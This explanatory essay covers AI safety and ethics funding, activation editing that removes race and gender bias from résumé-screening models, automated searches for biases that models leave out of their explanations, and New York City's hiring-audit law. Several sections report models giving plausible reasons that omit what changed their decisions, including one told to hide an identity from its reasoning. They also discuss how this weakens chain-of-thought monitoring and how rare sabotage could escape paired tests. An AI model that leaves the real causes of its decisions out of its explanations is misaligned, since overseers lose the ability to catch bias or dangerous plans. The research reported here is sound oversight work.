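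Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail when their input is corrupted or unusual. The smallest was "undesirable behaviour", which includes the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering, the kind that keeps aircraft and nuclear plants reliable. They worry that presenting it as a project to prevent extinction drives away potential contributors and makes people who doubt the predictions resist safety measures in general.

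Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count depends heavily on where they looked. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, before most research on language-model agents appeared, and covered mainly peer-reviewed work. It left out most preprints and the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people worried about catastrophe publish much of their thinking. They acknowledge all this. The search word "robust" also brought in papers on making classifiers tolerate mislabelled data, by engineers many of whom may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The review is good evidence that much work that deserves the name "safety" concerns present systems, but weak evidence about how people use grants meant to prevent catastrophe.

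Work on present systems also doesn't necessarily address the present harms that ethics researchers care about. For example, a hiring model that handles noisy data well can still discriminate consistently. Privacy violations come up under two of the eight types of risk, but discrimination has no type of its own.

The review still helps interpret the co-authorship study, whose safety keywords included "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), "testing" and "human feedback". Many of the 2,874 pure safety papers are therefore probably about systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller measured a gap between two sets of topics and methods, which only partly matches the divide between present and future concerns.

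### Where the money goes

There are about as many papers on safety as on ethics, but philanthropic money is not evenly split between them. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the total Müller and Spielkamp had counted for alignment research. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

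Other funders are growing too. The estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to roughly $1.8 billion for 2026, up from about $550 million in 2025, though many entries are guesses and some money is counted twice. Government-backed programmes are much smaller. Britain's Alignment Project had just over £27 million in total after OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

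The clearest counterpart for present harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, Mellon and Mozilla. It plans to spend $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*), an average of $100 million a year, or about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The first grants were small and included $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, which works on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil rights (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026).

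Not all of this money funds research on harm. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community-led projects in education, work and the economy, and arts and culture. But comparing two philanthropic programmes leaves out universities and public research agencies, which probably pay for much of the work of ethics researchers, since they publish as many conference papers as safety researchers. There seems to be no total for spending on present harms to compare with the safety figures.

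Some funders support work on both catastrophic risk and present harm. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, promised to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on areas including life sciences, jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The resilience programme could be classed under either category, since it begins with engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, human control over models and AI's effects on young people, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*. Coefficient Giving also funds both kinds of work, and is offering $10–30 million for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

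The foundations behind Humanity AI usually support causes such as the arts, labour and democracy, so their money probably wouldn't otherwise have gone to safety research. But money from the OpenAI Foundation's 2026 pledge that goes to model safety can't also go to displaced workers.

The two communities may compete more directly for people. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to offer higher salaries so that they can compete for top talent. Their main rivals for staff are presumably AI companies, but a graduate trained in interpretability could also audit hiring software for bias, and a group that depends on a $500,000 grant would struggle to match those salaries.

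## Removing race and gender bias from inside a hiring model

Interpretability has already produced a practical way to reduce discrimination in hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that language models screening résumés treated otherwise identical candidates differently depending on their apparent race or gender. Telling the models not to discriminate often failed, and editing their activations worked much better.

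### Instructions that worked only in simple tests

Karvonen and Marks gave a model several versions of each of 111 real résumés from IT workers, changing the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They asked it whether to interview each candidate. Since the qualifications stayed the same, a consistent gap in interview rates between the versions is bias.

Each prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination. The simplest reminded the model of the law, and another told it neither to favour nor to harm historically disadvantaged groups. The warnings seemed to be enough in this simple test. Averaged across the warnings, the gap between Black and White candidates was at most about 2 percentage points in each of four open models, whose internals anyone can download and edit.

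Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some tests also included a rule to accept only candidates in the top 10%. With details about Meta in the prompt, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to almost 12. Three commercial models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking commercial models to reason before they answered mostly removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt included the top 10% rule. The gap was larger than average under some warnings, and reached about 15 points under one of them.

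Whenever a clear bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but the gap stayed about the same size when they deleted that language. The gap also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir, and its cause is still unknown.

A later and much larger audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), found bias in the same direction in some newer models. It gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. The newer models either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no measurable gap by race or gender, so developers may be fixing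 the problem. But the prompts in this audit gave little more than the firm, job title and location, and the models that Karvonen and Marks tested also looked nearly unbiased until the prompt included a careers page.

Bias can also run the other way, against non-White candidates and women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small open models with differently worded job adverts. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the models' scores for non-White candidates, and words such as "competitive", combined with matching job titles, lowered them for women. An employer can't correct for bias by adding a few points to one group's scores, because the right correction depends on the model and the advert. Stopping the model from using race would work whichever group the bias favors.

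The warnings were supposed to achieve that. They probably failed because, as *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* argues, such instructions rely on the model's own implicit understanding of bias. If a careers page changes how a model weighs a name, and the model does not represent that change as discrimination, an instruction not to discriminate may have no effect on it.

### How the edit works

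Karvonen and Marks used a technique called affine concept editing, which other researchers had developed while studying why models refuse some requests. It assumes that a model represents an attribute such as race as a position along one direction in its activations. The edit moves every candidate to the same position along that direction and leaves everything else alone. For each attribute and each layer, it works as follows:

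1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies, so that naturally large numbers don't dominate, and rescale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction, *b* = ½(⟨*r*₊, *u*⟩ + ⟨*r*₋, *u*⟩). The brackets mean "multiply the matching numbers and add up the results", which measures how far one list extends along the other.
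4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the group averages are (2, 3) and (0, 3). They differ only in the first number, so *u* = (1, 0), and the midpoint is *b* = ½(2 + 0) = 1. Suppose also that two copies of a résumé with different names have activations (2.5, 4) and (−0.3, 4). The first is 1.5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.5 × (1, 0). The second is 1.3 below it, so the edit adds 1.3 × (1, 0). Both become (1, 4), so the later layers receive the same numbers for both candidates. The edit doesn't change the second number, which might represent experience.

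Setting the first number to zero would also make the candidates identical. But in this example, zero is the average for the second group, so the model would treat everyone as a member of that group. In a real model, zero may be far from anything the later layers normally receive. When Karvonen and Marks used zero in the Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

The edit may not remove all information about race. Earlier research had shown that no linear classifier (a program that adds up weighted numbers) can recover an attribute if the group averages are identical. The edit would make the averages identical at that layer, for the texts used to find *u*, if it skipped the division in step 2. The division may turn *u* slightly away from the true difference between the groups, so part of that difference can survive. Karvonen and Marks kept the division because it reduced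 the damage to Gemma-3's general knowledge. Their goal was to make the model's decisions fairer, which doesn't require removing every representation of race.

### What changed and what it cost

The table gives the average gap between Black and White candidates across the four warnings, calculated from the detailed results that Karvonen and Marks published. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates. The last column shows how far the model's score fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering many subjects.

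| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and the edit | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

Karvonen and Marks report that, across all their tests, the edit typically reduced bias to under 1% and always to below 2.5%. These figures are averages across warnings, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Under individual warnings, the edited Mistral Small ranged from favouring White candidates by 3.2 points to favouring Black candidates by 1.8, and the edited Gemma-3 12B once favoured women by 5.4 points. The small gaps could easily be due to chance, since 3 points is only about seven decisions out of 222. Even the largest gap is far below the 15 points that Mistral Small reached without the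 edit.

The most impressive result comes from a test in which Karvonen and Marks replaced candidates' names with a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small favoured the graduates of Black colleges by about 7.6 points. The edit reduced Mistral Small's gap to 1 point and left Gemma-3 12B favouring graduates of the other colleges by about 2. They had found the race direction using separate artificial decision scenarios, so it transferred to a clue they had not used to find it. The direction could also partly encode differences in the colleges' prestige, but race is the simpler explanation.

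For an employer, the edit's effect on hiring decisions matters more than its effect on MMLU. With Meta's details in the prompt, the edit reduced the share of Black candidates whom Mistral Small would interview from about 46% to 33%, while the share of White candidates stayed at about 33–34%. Gemma-3 12B's rates rose for both groups, from 48% to 67% for White candidates and from 59% to 67% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain why both of Gemma's rates ended up higher than either was before, which means the edit also made the model more lenient.

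They also did not test whether the edited models chose better candidates, which would require an independent measure of candidate quality. The models' recommendations were questionable even without the edit. With General Motors' details and the top 10% rule, Gemma-3 12B recommended about 59% of candidates before the edit and 74% after it.

### Reasoning that never mentioned race

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether someone could have caught the bias by reading the models' chains of thought. They searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. In the settings where the commercial models were measurably biased, they found no explanations that mentioned race or gender with either method.

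They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it recommended interviewing Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. One of these résumés listed about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, Claude wrote that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview despite some problems with the résumé's format. When the name was Todd Baker, it cited the format and the military background as reasons to reject him.

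Some of the 63 decisions may have been so close that any small change to the text would have flipped them, in which case the explanations left out no racial motive, but that can't account for a consistent gap of 10 points. A recruiter would have seen a problem with the explanation for Baker only after also reading the one for Williams. Researchers have since built tools that search for such unstated biases automatically.

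The result is also a warning for anyone who relies on chains of thought to catch dangerous plans, but Karvonen and Marks give a good reason not to generalise too far. A model can judge a résumé without writing anything down, so it can add a plausible justification afterwards, but it may need to write out the steps of a complicated plan to carry it out.

Examining a model's internals may eventually help when its chain of thought doesn't reveal bias. In exploratory work, Karvonen and Marks saw signs that features related to race and gender were active in the later layers even when the chain of thought mentioned neither. They tried to use these signals to predict which warnings would fail, but the results were inconsistent, and they caution that with so few models and so many possible analyses, they could have found spurious patterns.

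### Why earlier attempts did worse

Researchers were removing bias from language software long before ChatGPT. Older systems represented each word as a fixed list of numbers, called a word embedding. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direction in these embeddings that corresponded to gender, with "man" related to "computer programmer" as "woman" was to "homemaker". They proposed removing this direction from words that should be neutral. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that this mostly hid the bias. Stereotypically female occupations were no longer closer to "woman", but they were still close to one another, so a program could identify which words had originally been associated with women. Karvonen and Marks partly avoid this problem by measuring decisions instead of distances between words. But some information about race may remain after their edit too, and it could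 affect kinds of decisions they didn't test.

Two months earlier, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reported much weaker results with a related method. Nguyen and Tan tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications. Instructions were even less useful than in the later study. Gemma's hiring bias more than doubled after one simple request not to discriminate, and other instructions made the model reject every applicant.

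Nguyen and Tan looked for the part of a model's activations that encoded race by swapping pieces of activations between applicants. A swap succeeded if the model then decided as though the second applicant had the first one's name. Replacing that part with its average over all races reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The same method reduced LLaMA's bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring.

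The edit that Nguyen and Tan found for admissions also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring. But when they presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edited model rejected nearly everyone. Real applications come in many formats, so an employer couldn't rely on the edit.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem and deliberately found their directions in artificial texts to see whether the edit would still work on real résumés. It did, and several differences from Nguyen and Tan's study might explain why. Karvonen and Marks used models at least four times as large and changed one direction per attribute at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions at a single layer. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters or whether the edit would work with prompts that differ more from those already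 tested.

### Side effects of changing a model's internals

Affine concept editing is a form of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Steering often changes more than intended. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet using 29 features, directions in its activations that an automatic method had found and labelled by topic. Strengthening a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Strengthening either of two features related to neutrality and multiple perspectives lowered bias in nine categories. Steering too strongly with any of the 29 features damaged the model's general knowledge. *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024) reports similar losses in factual recall and reasoning.

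These experiments strengthened or weakened a feature by adding a fixed amount to the activations, which can push a model into states it would never reach by itself. Moving everyone to the midpoint between two groups is gentler. But when Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested affine concept editing itself in *SteeringSafety*, on questions about stereotypes and hateful statements, the gains were modest. No method they tried improved the bias results of their three small models by as much as 20%, perhaps because the models already did well. With affine concept editing, the improvement was two to four times the typical unintended change in other behaviours, compared with five to seven times for a method that sets the direction to zero.

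That seems to contradict Karvonen and Marks's experience with Gemma-3, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. They used different models, and Siu and colleagues applied the affine edit at one layer but the zeroing method at all layers. Still, their results show that the edit's success on résumés doesn't necessarily carry over to other forms of bias.

An edit can also appear to work for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped answers in models with only initial training, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in models with further training. Commercial assistants have had such further training. Karvonen and Marks's checks on interview rates and MMLU would catch a badly damaged model but could miss a subtler change, such as less weight on volunteer work. Goyal and Daumé observe that tests of whether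 steering changes only the intended property remain limited, especially for closely related behaviours.

Some of these problems may become predictable. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) describes a way to partly forecast which features would have wide side effects, although the best predictors differed between models. For now, a company would have to repeat its tests with every new model.

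Steering isn't generally better than giving instructions either. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026, *Steering LLMs?*) improved the way researchers choose features, but prompting still worked better than steering on a benchmark that measures how well each method gets a model to write about a given topic. Hiring is unusual because the attribute to suppress is known in advance and easy to vary, and because models write about a requested topic far more reliably than they disregard a name they have already read.

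### Equal treatment and fair hiring

Even a perfect edit would only guarantee that a candidate gets the same answer whatever name is on the résumé, and real applicants' résumés differ in more than the name. Suppose a model ignores race completely but prefers people who have done unpaid internships, which fewer Black applicants could afford. If it recommends 50 of 100 White applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the second rate is 70% of the first. Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain that American regulators treat anything below 80% as initial evidence of discrimination, and that the employer then has to show that the criterion is relevant to the job. They also cite earlier research showing that such gaps can arise even when hiring software receives no information about race.

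The edit doesn't cause this problem, but an employer could wrongly present the edit as a solution. To address the problem, the employer could check whether internships predict good work and drop the preference if they don't. One of the four warnings in Karvonen and Marks's prompts similarly told the model to check whether a missing qualification was truly necessary.

Some people would object to the edit for the opposite reason. They think employers should give some preference to groups that have suffered discrimination, and the edit removes such a preference by closing a gap in favour of Black candidates. Gao and colleagues consider bias in either direction a failure of equal treatment. But even supporters of preferences have little reason to defend this one, because no employer chose it and it isn't consistent or open to challenge, as a deliberate policy could be. The gap appeared when someone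 added a careers page, shrank when the model had to explain its decisions, and returned when the model was told to be selective.

The study also covered only a few kinds of discrimination. Karvonen and Marks compared two races and two genders, and left out age, disability and pregnancy. They edited race and gender separately, which could miss a bias that affects a particular combination. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit in which leading models scored Black men lower but Black women higher. Those two effects would partly cancel in an overall comparison of Black and White candidates.

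All the résumés came from IT, and the prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use. In practice a person would often make the final decision, but this may not reduce the bias much. In another experiment that Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe, people screening résumés followed a moderately biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

The edit also requires access to the model's activations. An employer can apply it to an open model running on its own computers, but would need the developer to offer it as a service for models used over the internet, such as Claude or GPT. Karvonen and Marks could therefore measure bias in the commercial models but not remove it.

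### A safety grant spent on a present harm

Karvonen had a grant from the safety funder Open Philanthropy, and Marks is a safety researcher at Anthropic. Their study is a clear counterexample to the strongest form of the distraction claim, that money for safety does nothing for people AI already harms. But one study is little evidence of what a typical safety grant achieves. A funder interested only in discrimination might have achieved more with the same money by funding tests of real hiring software, or of age and disability bias.

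Removing a direction from a model's numbers was a way to reduce gender bias in word embeddings before safety researchers used it to study refusals, and Karvonen and Marks then applied it to bias again. Related techniques may also improve how developers train models. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often give higher scores to neat formatting than to correct content. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) suppressed ten features linked to formatting, which improved the reward models' accuracy on the hardest comparisons by 7.3 points on average.

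It is harder to see how the hiring edit itself would prevent a catastrophe. Karvonen and Marks could find the race direction because they knew what they were looking for and had plenty of texts that differed in exactly that respect. Someone who wanted to remove a hidden intention to deceive would first need texts in which a model definitely had that intention.

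## Finding biases that a model does not admit

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to look for race and gender bias. An employer or a bank also needs to know about biases that nobody has thought to test for, and reading a model's explanations won't help if the explanations leave them out. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for these hidden biases, meaning attributes of an application that systematically change a model's decision but that the model rarely gives as a reason.

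### How the search works

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 job applications from Karvonen and Marks's dataset, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. For each task, they sorted the applications into ten groups with similar text and picked three from each, so that the 30 would cover most of the variety. They then asked OpenAI's o3 model which attributes in these 30 might influence a biased or dishonest person. They did not show o3 the tested models' decisions, so its suggestions, which ranged from race to the professionalism of an email address, were guesses.

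For each attribute, o3 also wrote instructions for making it more and less prominent. A cheaper model followed these instructions to produce two versions of each application, for example one from a man and one from a woman. The versions often differed in more than the intended attribute. When the model replaced a community college with Harvard to vary school prestige, it also replaced a two-year degree with a bachelor's. In another case, it was supposed to vary age but also changed the amount of work experience. Another model checked for such problems, and the researchers dropped 235 of 556 attributes because too few of their pairs passed.

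They also dropped any attribute that a model gave as a reason in more than 30% of its decisions on the original applications, since that bias would not be hidden. Later they applied the same limit to the pairs in which the model's decision changed. Merely repeating that the applicant was a woman did not count as giving a reason. They ran a statistical test on the remaining attributes.

### Separating a bias from chance

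Suppose a model judges 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. In most pairs it makes the same decision twice, which is no sign of bias. In 150 pairs it approves only the applicant from a minority religion, and in 90 it approves only the one from the majority religion. If religion made no difference, these 240 pairs would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

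(150 − 90)² / (150 + 90) = 3,600 / 240 = 15.

Chance alone would produce a value this high only about once in 10,000 tests. The gap in approval rates is 60 / 2,500, or 2.4 percentage points.

A researcher who tests 40 attributes needs a stricter standard than one who tests a single attribute. At the usual threshold of 0.05, an attribute that makes no difference still has a one in twenty chance of looking significant, so 40 such attributes would produce two false alarms on average. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests (0.05 / 40 = 0.00125) keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The split of 150 to 90 passes, with a p-value of about 0.0001. A split of 140 to 100 has a p-value of about 0.01, so it would count as a finding if religion were the only attribute tested, but not if it were one of 40.

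To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues started with about 200 pairs per attribute and doubled the number at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly makes false positives more likely, so they required much stronger evidence at the early stages. With 40 attributes, the McNemar's test statistic must reach about 42 when only a quarter of the applications have been used, compared with about 10.4 when all of them have. They also stopped testing an attribute once simulations showed that it had less than a 1% chance of reaching the threshold. Stopping early cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for all seven models and three tasks.

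### What the models left out

The search found 52 hidden biases. The table combines those that came from different tests of the same attribute, such as changing a name and changing a pronoun.

| Task | Version the models favoured | Models affected, out of 7 | Gap in acceptance rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| | Black | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| | Speaks Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
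| Loans | Female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| | Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| | Flawless English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| | Ethnic minority | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial, ethnic or religious bias favoured minorities. Karvonen and Marks had found biases in the same direction, with larger gaps, perhaps because their models mostly answered without reasoning first. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

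The biases about language are new. A man with a good credit score asked to borrow about $74,000 for a vacation. Gemma 3 27B rejected him when he wrote casually, citing the vacation as a red flag. When he made the same request in formal language, it treated his finances as outweighing that concern.

QwQ-32B preferred Spanish speakers for a job at Meta that did not require Spanish. The researchers then tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models to see whether they favored language skills in general. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect, which suggests that the models were responding to ethnicity. But each test used only 200 pairs, and none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

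Claude Sonnet 4 showed the religious bias, approving applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation, Claude treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other. It cited religion in neither response. Across all pairs in which the decision changed, it cited religion in 12.4% of its responses.

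That percentage may understate how often Claude acknowledged the influence of religion. The published figures imply that the decision changed in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs, about 220 times in favour of the minority religion and 130 times against it. The models' settings allowed them to answer the same question differently, so many of these changes were probably random, and no single pair can prove that religion mattered. Religion may have caused as few as 90 of the changes, and Claude cited it in about 43. If those 43 were all among the 90, Claude acknowledged the influence of religion nearly half the time.

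The evidence on ethnicity is stronger. Claude favoured minority applicants by 6.0 points but cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the changed decisions, or two or three out of about 150. One applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude suspected fraud because janitors earn far less. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan.

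### How solid the findings are

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively and leave it to others to judge which of these effects are unfair. An employer may reasonably value Spanish, but a bank would struggle to justify rejecting someone for casual wording, and penalising grammatical mistakes could especially hurt immigrants. A real immigrant might gain from a foreign name and lose from imperfect English, and tests that change one attribute at a time can't show which effect is larger.

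Only 35 of the 52 biases have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The other 17 intervals probably include zero because the researchers treated the two versions of each application as unrelated samples. In the example with 150 and 90 changed decisions, if the model approves about half of all applications, this method gives an interval from −0.4 to 5.2 points, while a method that accounts for the pairing gives 1.2 to 3.6. So the 17 biases may well be real, though some could be very small.

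The AI raters also make mistakes. GPT-5-mini, which judged whether a model had given an attribute as a reason, agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. It tended to count an attribute as a stated reason when the humans did not, so the search probably missed some hidden biases. In a separate check, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour certain applicants, and the search found 34 of 40 such biases.

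A more basic problem is that the search counts an attribute as openly cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this, noting an applicant's background and then calling it irrelevant to the loan. If the background affected the decision anyway, Grok's explanation was false, yet the search would not report a hidden bias. The search found fewer hidden biases in Grok than in the other six models, but this doesn't show that Grok treated applicants most equally.

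### The same gap in the oversight of advanced AI

Many safety researchers hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Hidden biases are a problem for this plan because they show that a model's explanation can be sensible and still omit something that affected its decision. It makes little difference to an overseer whether the model concealed the influence or had no access to it.

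QwQ-32B cited 96 of the 99 attributes that significantly affected its loan decisions, but the three it left out all concerned gender or race, where an overseer would least want omissions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ, which had extra training in reasoning, with a model built on the same base without that training. The other model cited 104 of 107 attributes and also had three hidden biases. Earlier research had found that reasoning models were much more likely than other models to admit being influenced by an obvious hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. That advantage may not extend to influences that a model picked up in training.

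Models can also leave an influence out of their stated reasoning when told to. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, respond to political statements as a Republican or a Democrat. It mentioned the assumed identity in 18% to 89% of cases, depending on the identity. When they told it to keep the identity out of its reasoning, it never mentioned being a Republican, but posing as one still raised its rate of agreement by 23 points.

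The main reply, which Karvonen and Marks also make, is that a complicated plan, unlike a loan decision, may require written steps. That is a good reason to expect chains of thought to reveal some dangerous plans, but less reason to expect them to reveal the motive behind a plan, which could influence the steps without appearing in any of them.

Paired tests could help find behaviour that a model does not admit, because they measure what it does rather than relying on its explanation. A safety researcher could give a model the same task with and without signs that the developers are watching, and check whether its behaviour changes even though its reasoning doesn't mention those signs. But the method is better suited to small, frequent effects than to rare ones. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and a correction for multiple tests, Arcuschin and colleagues could reliably detect gaps of about 4 to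 5 points. They would almost certainly miss a model that sabotaged one task in 10,000, which could be enough to cause a disaster.

Safety and fairness researchers also both have an interest in how companies train models to explain themselves. A bank embarrassed by a model that speculated about applicants' ethnicity, as Grok did, might want the developer to train it to stop. If the training removed the comments but left the bias, auditors would lose a warning sign. For the same reason, safety researchers object to training that makes chains of thought look harmless.

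Arcuschin and Chanin worked on the project with support from MATS, a programme for research on AI alignment and security, and a co-author had a grant from OpenAI's fund for research on controlling superhuman AI. As with Karvonen and Marks, money meant for long-term safety paid for a study of discrimination. In this case, though, the finding that models leave out some of their reasons is directly useful for both purposes.

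### Audits that compare names and audits that compare groups

Conventional audits usually start with an attribute that the auditor has chosen. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, and generally rated women more qualified. Most still offered women less money. The average gap was under 3 cents per dollar, but it reached 11 cents for one model in consulting.

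The study was published in April 2026, but it is based on a 2024 thesis and covers models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so it shows little about current systems. Its design still shows a weakness in the automated search, which looked only at yes-or-no decisions. An employer who tested only whether a model would hire women might conclude that it favoured them and never notice the lower pay.

Other audits compare how different groups of real applicants fare. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) had nine language models score about 10,000 real applications, with names and other personal details removed. For each model, it calculated the share of each racial group that scored above the median, then divided the lowest share by the highest. This impact ratio ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and only one model reached American regulators'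 threshold of 0.8.

A test that changed only the names would have missed these gaps, which could reflect real differences in qualifications, unfair criteria or both. An independent replication would be useful because Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and their own product had the best ratio, 0.96.

### New York's audit law in practice

New York City has required audits of this kind since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance says that employers don't have to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments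 on AI Use*.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* summarises *Null Compliance* (2024), in which students searched company websites and, among 267 employers with open jobs covered by the law, found audit reports for only 14 and notices for only 12. The rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and employers have wide discretion to decide that a tool falls outside the law because a person makes the final decision.

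The published audits are often uninformative. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 of them. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in comparisons that involved race. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most. In the worst case, if the applicants with missing data all belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%. Some audits pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that included none of its own applicants. Others used invented data, including scores from a random number generator.

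Enforcement has been weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review of the responsible city agency that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the agency.

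Pressure on employers may now be growing. A state amendment signed that same month lets people challenge practices that have discriminatory effects, even unintended ones, so an employer that ignores a bad audit risks a lawsuit. The city agency's new commissioner has also created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists and warned about harmful algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). It is too early to know whether these changes will improve compliance with Local Law 144.

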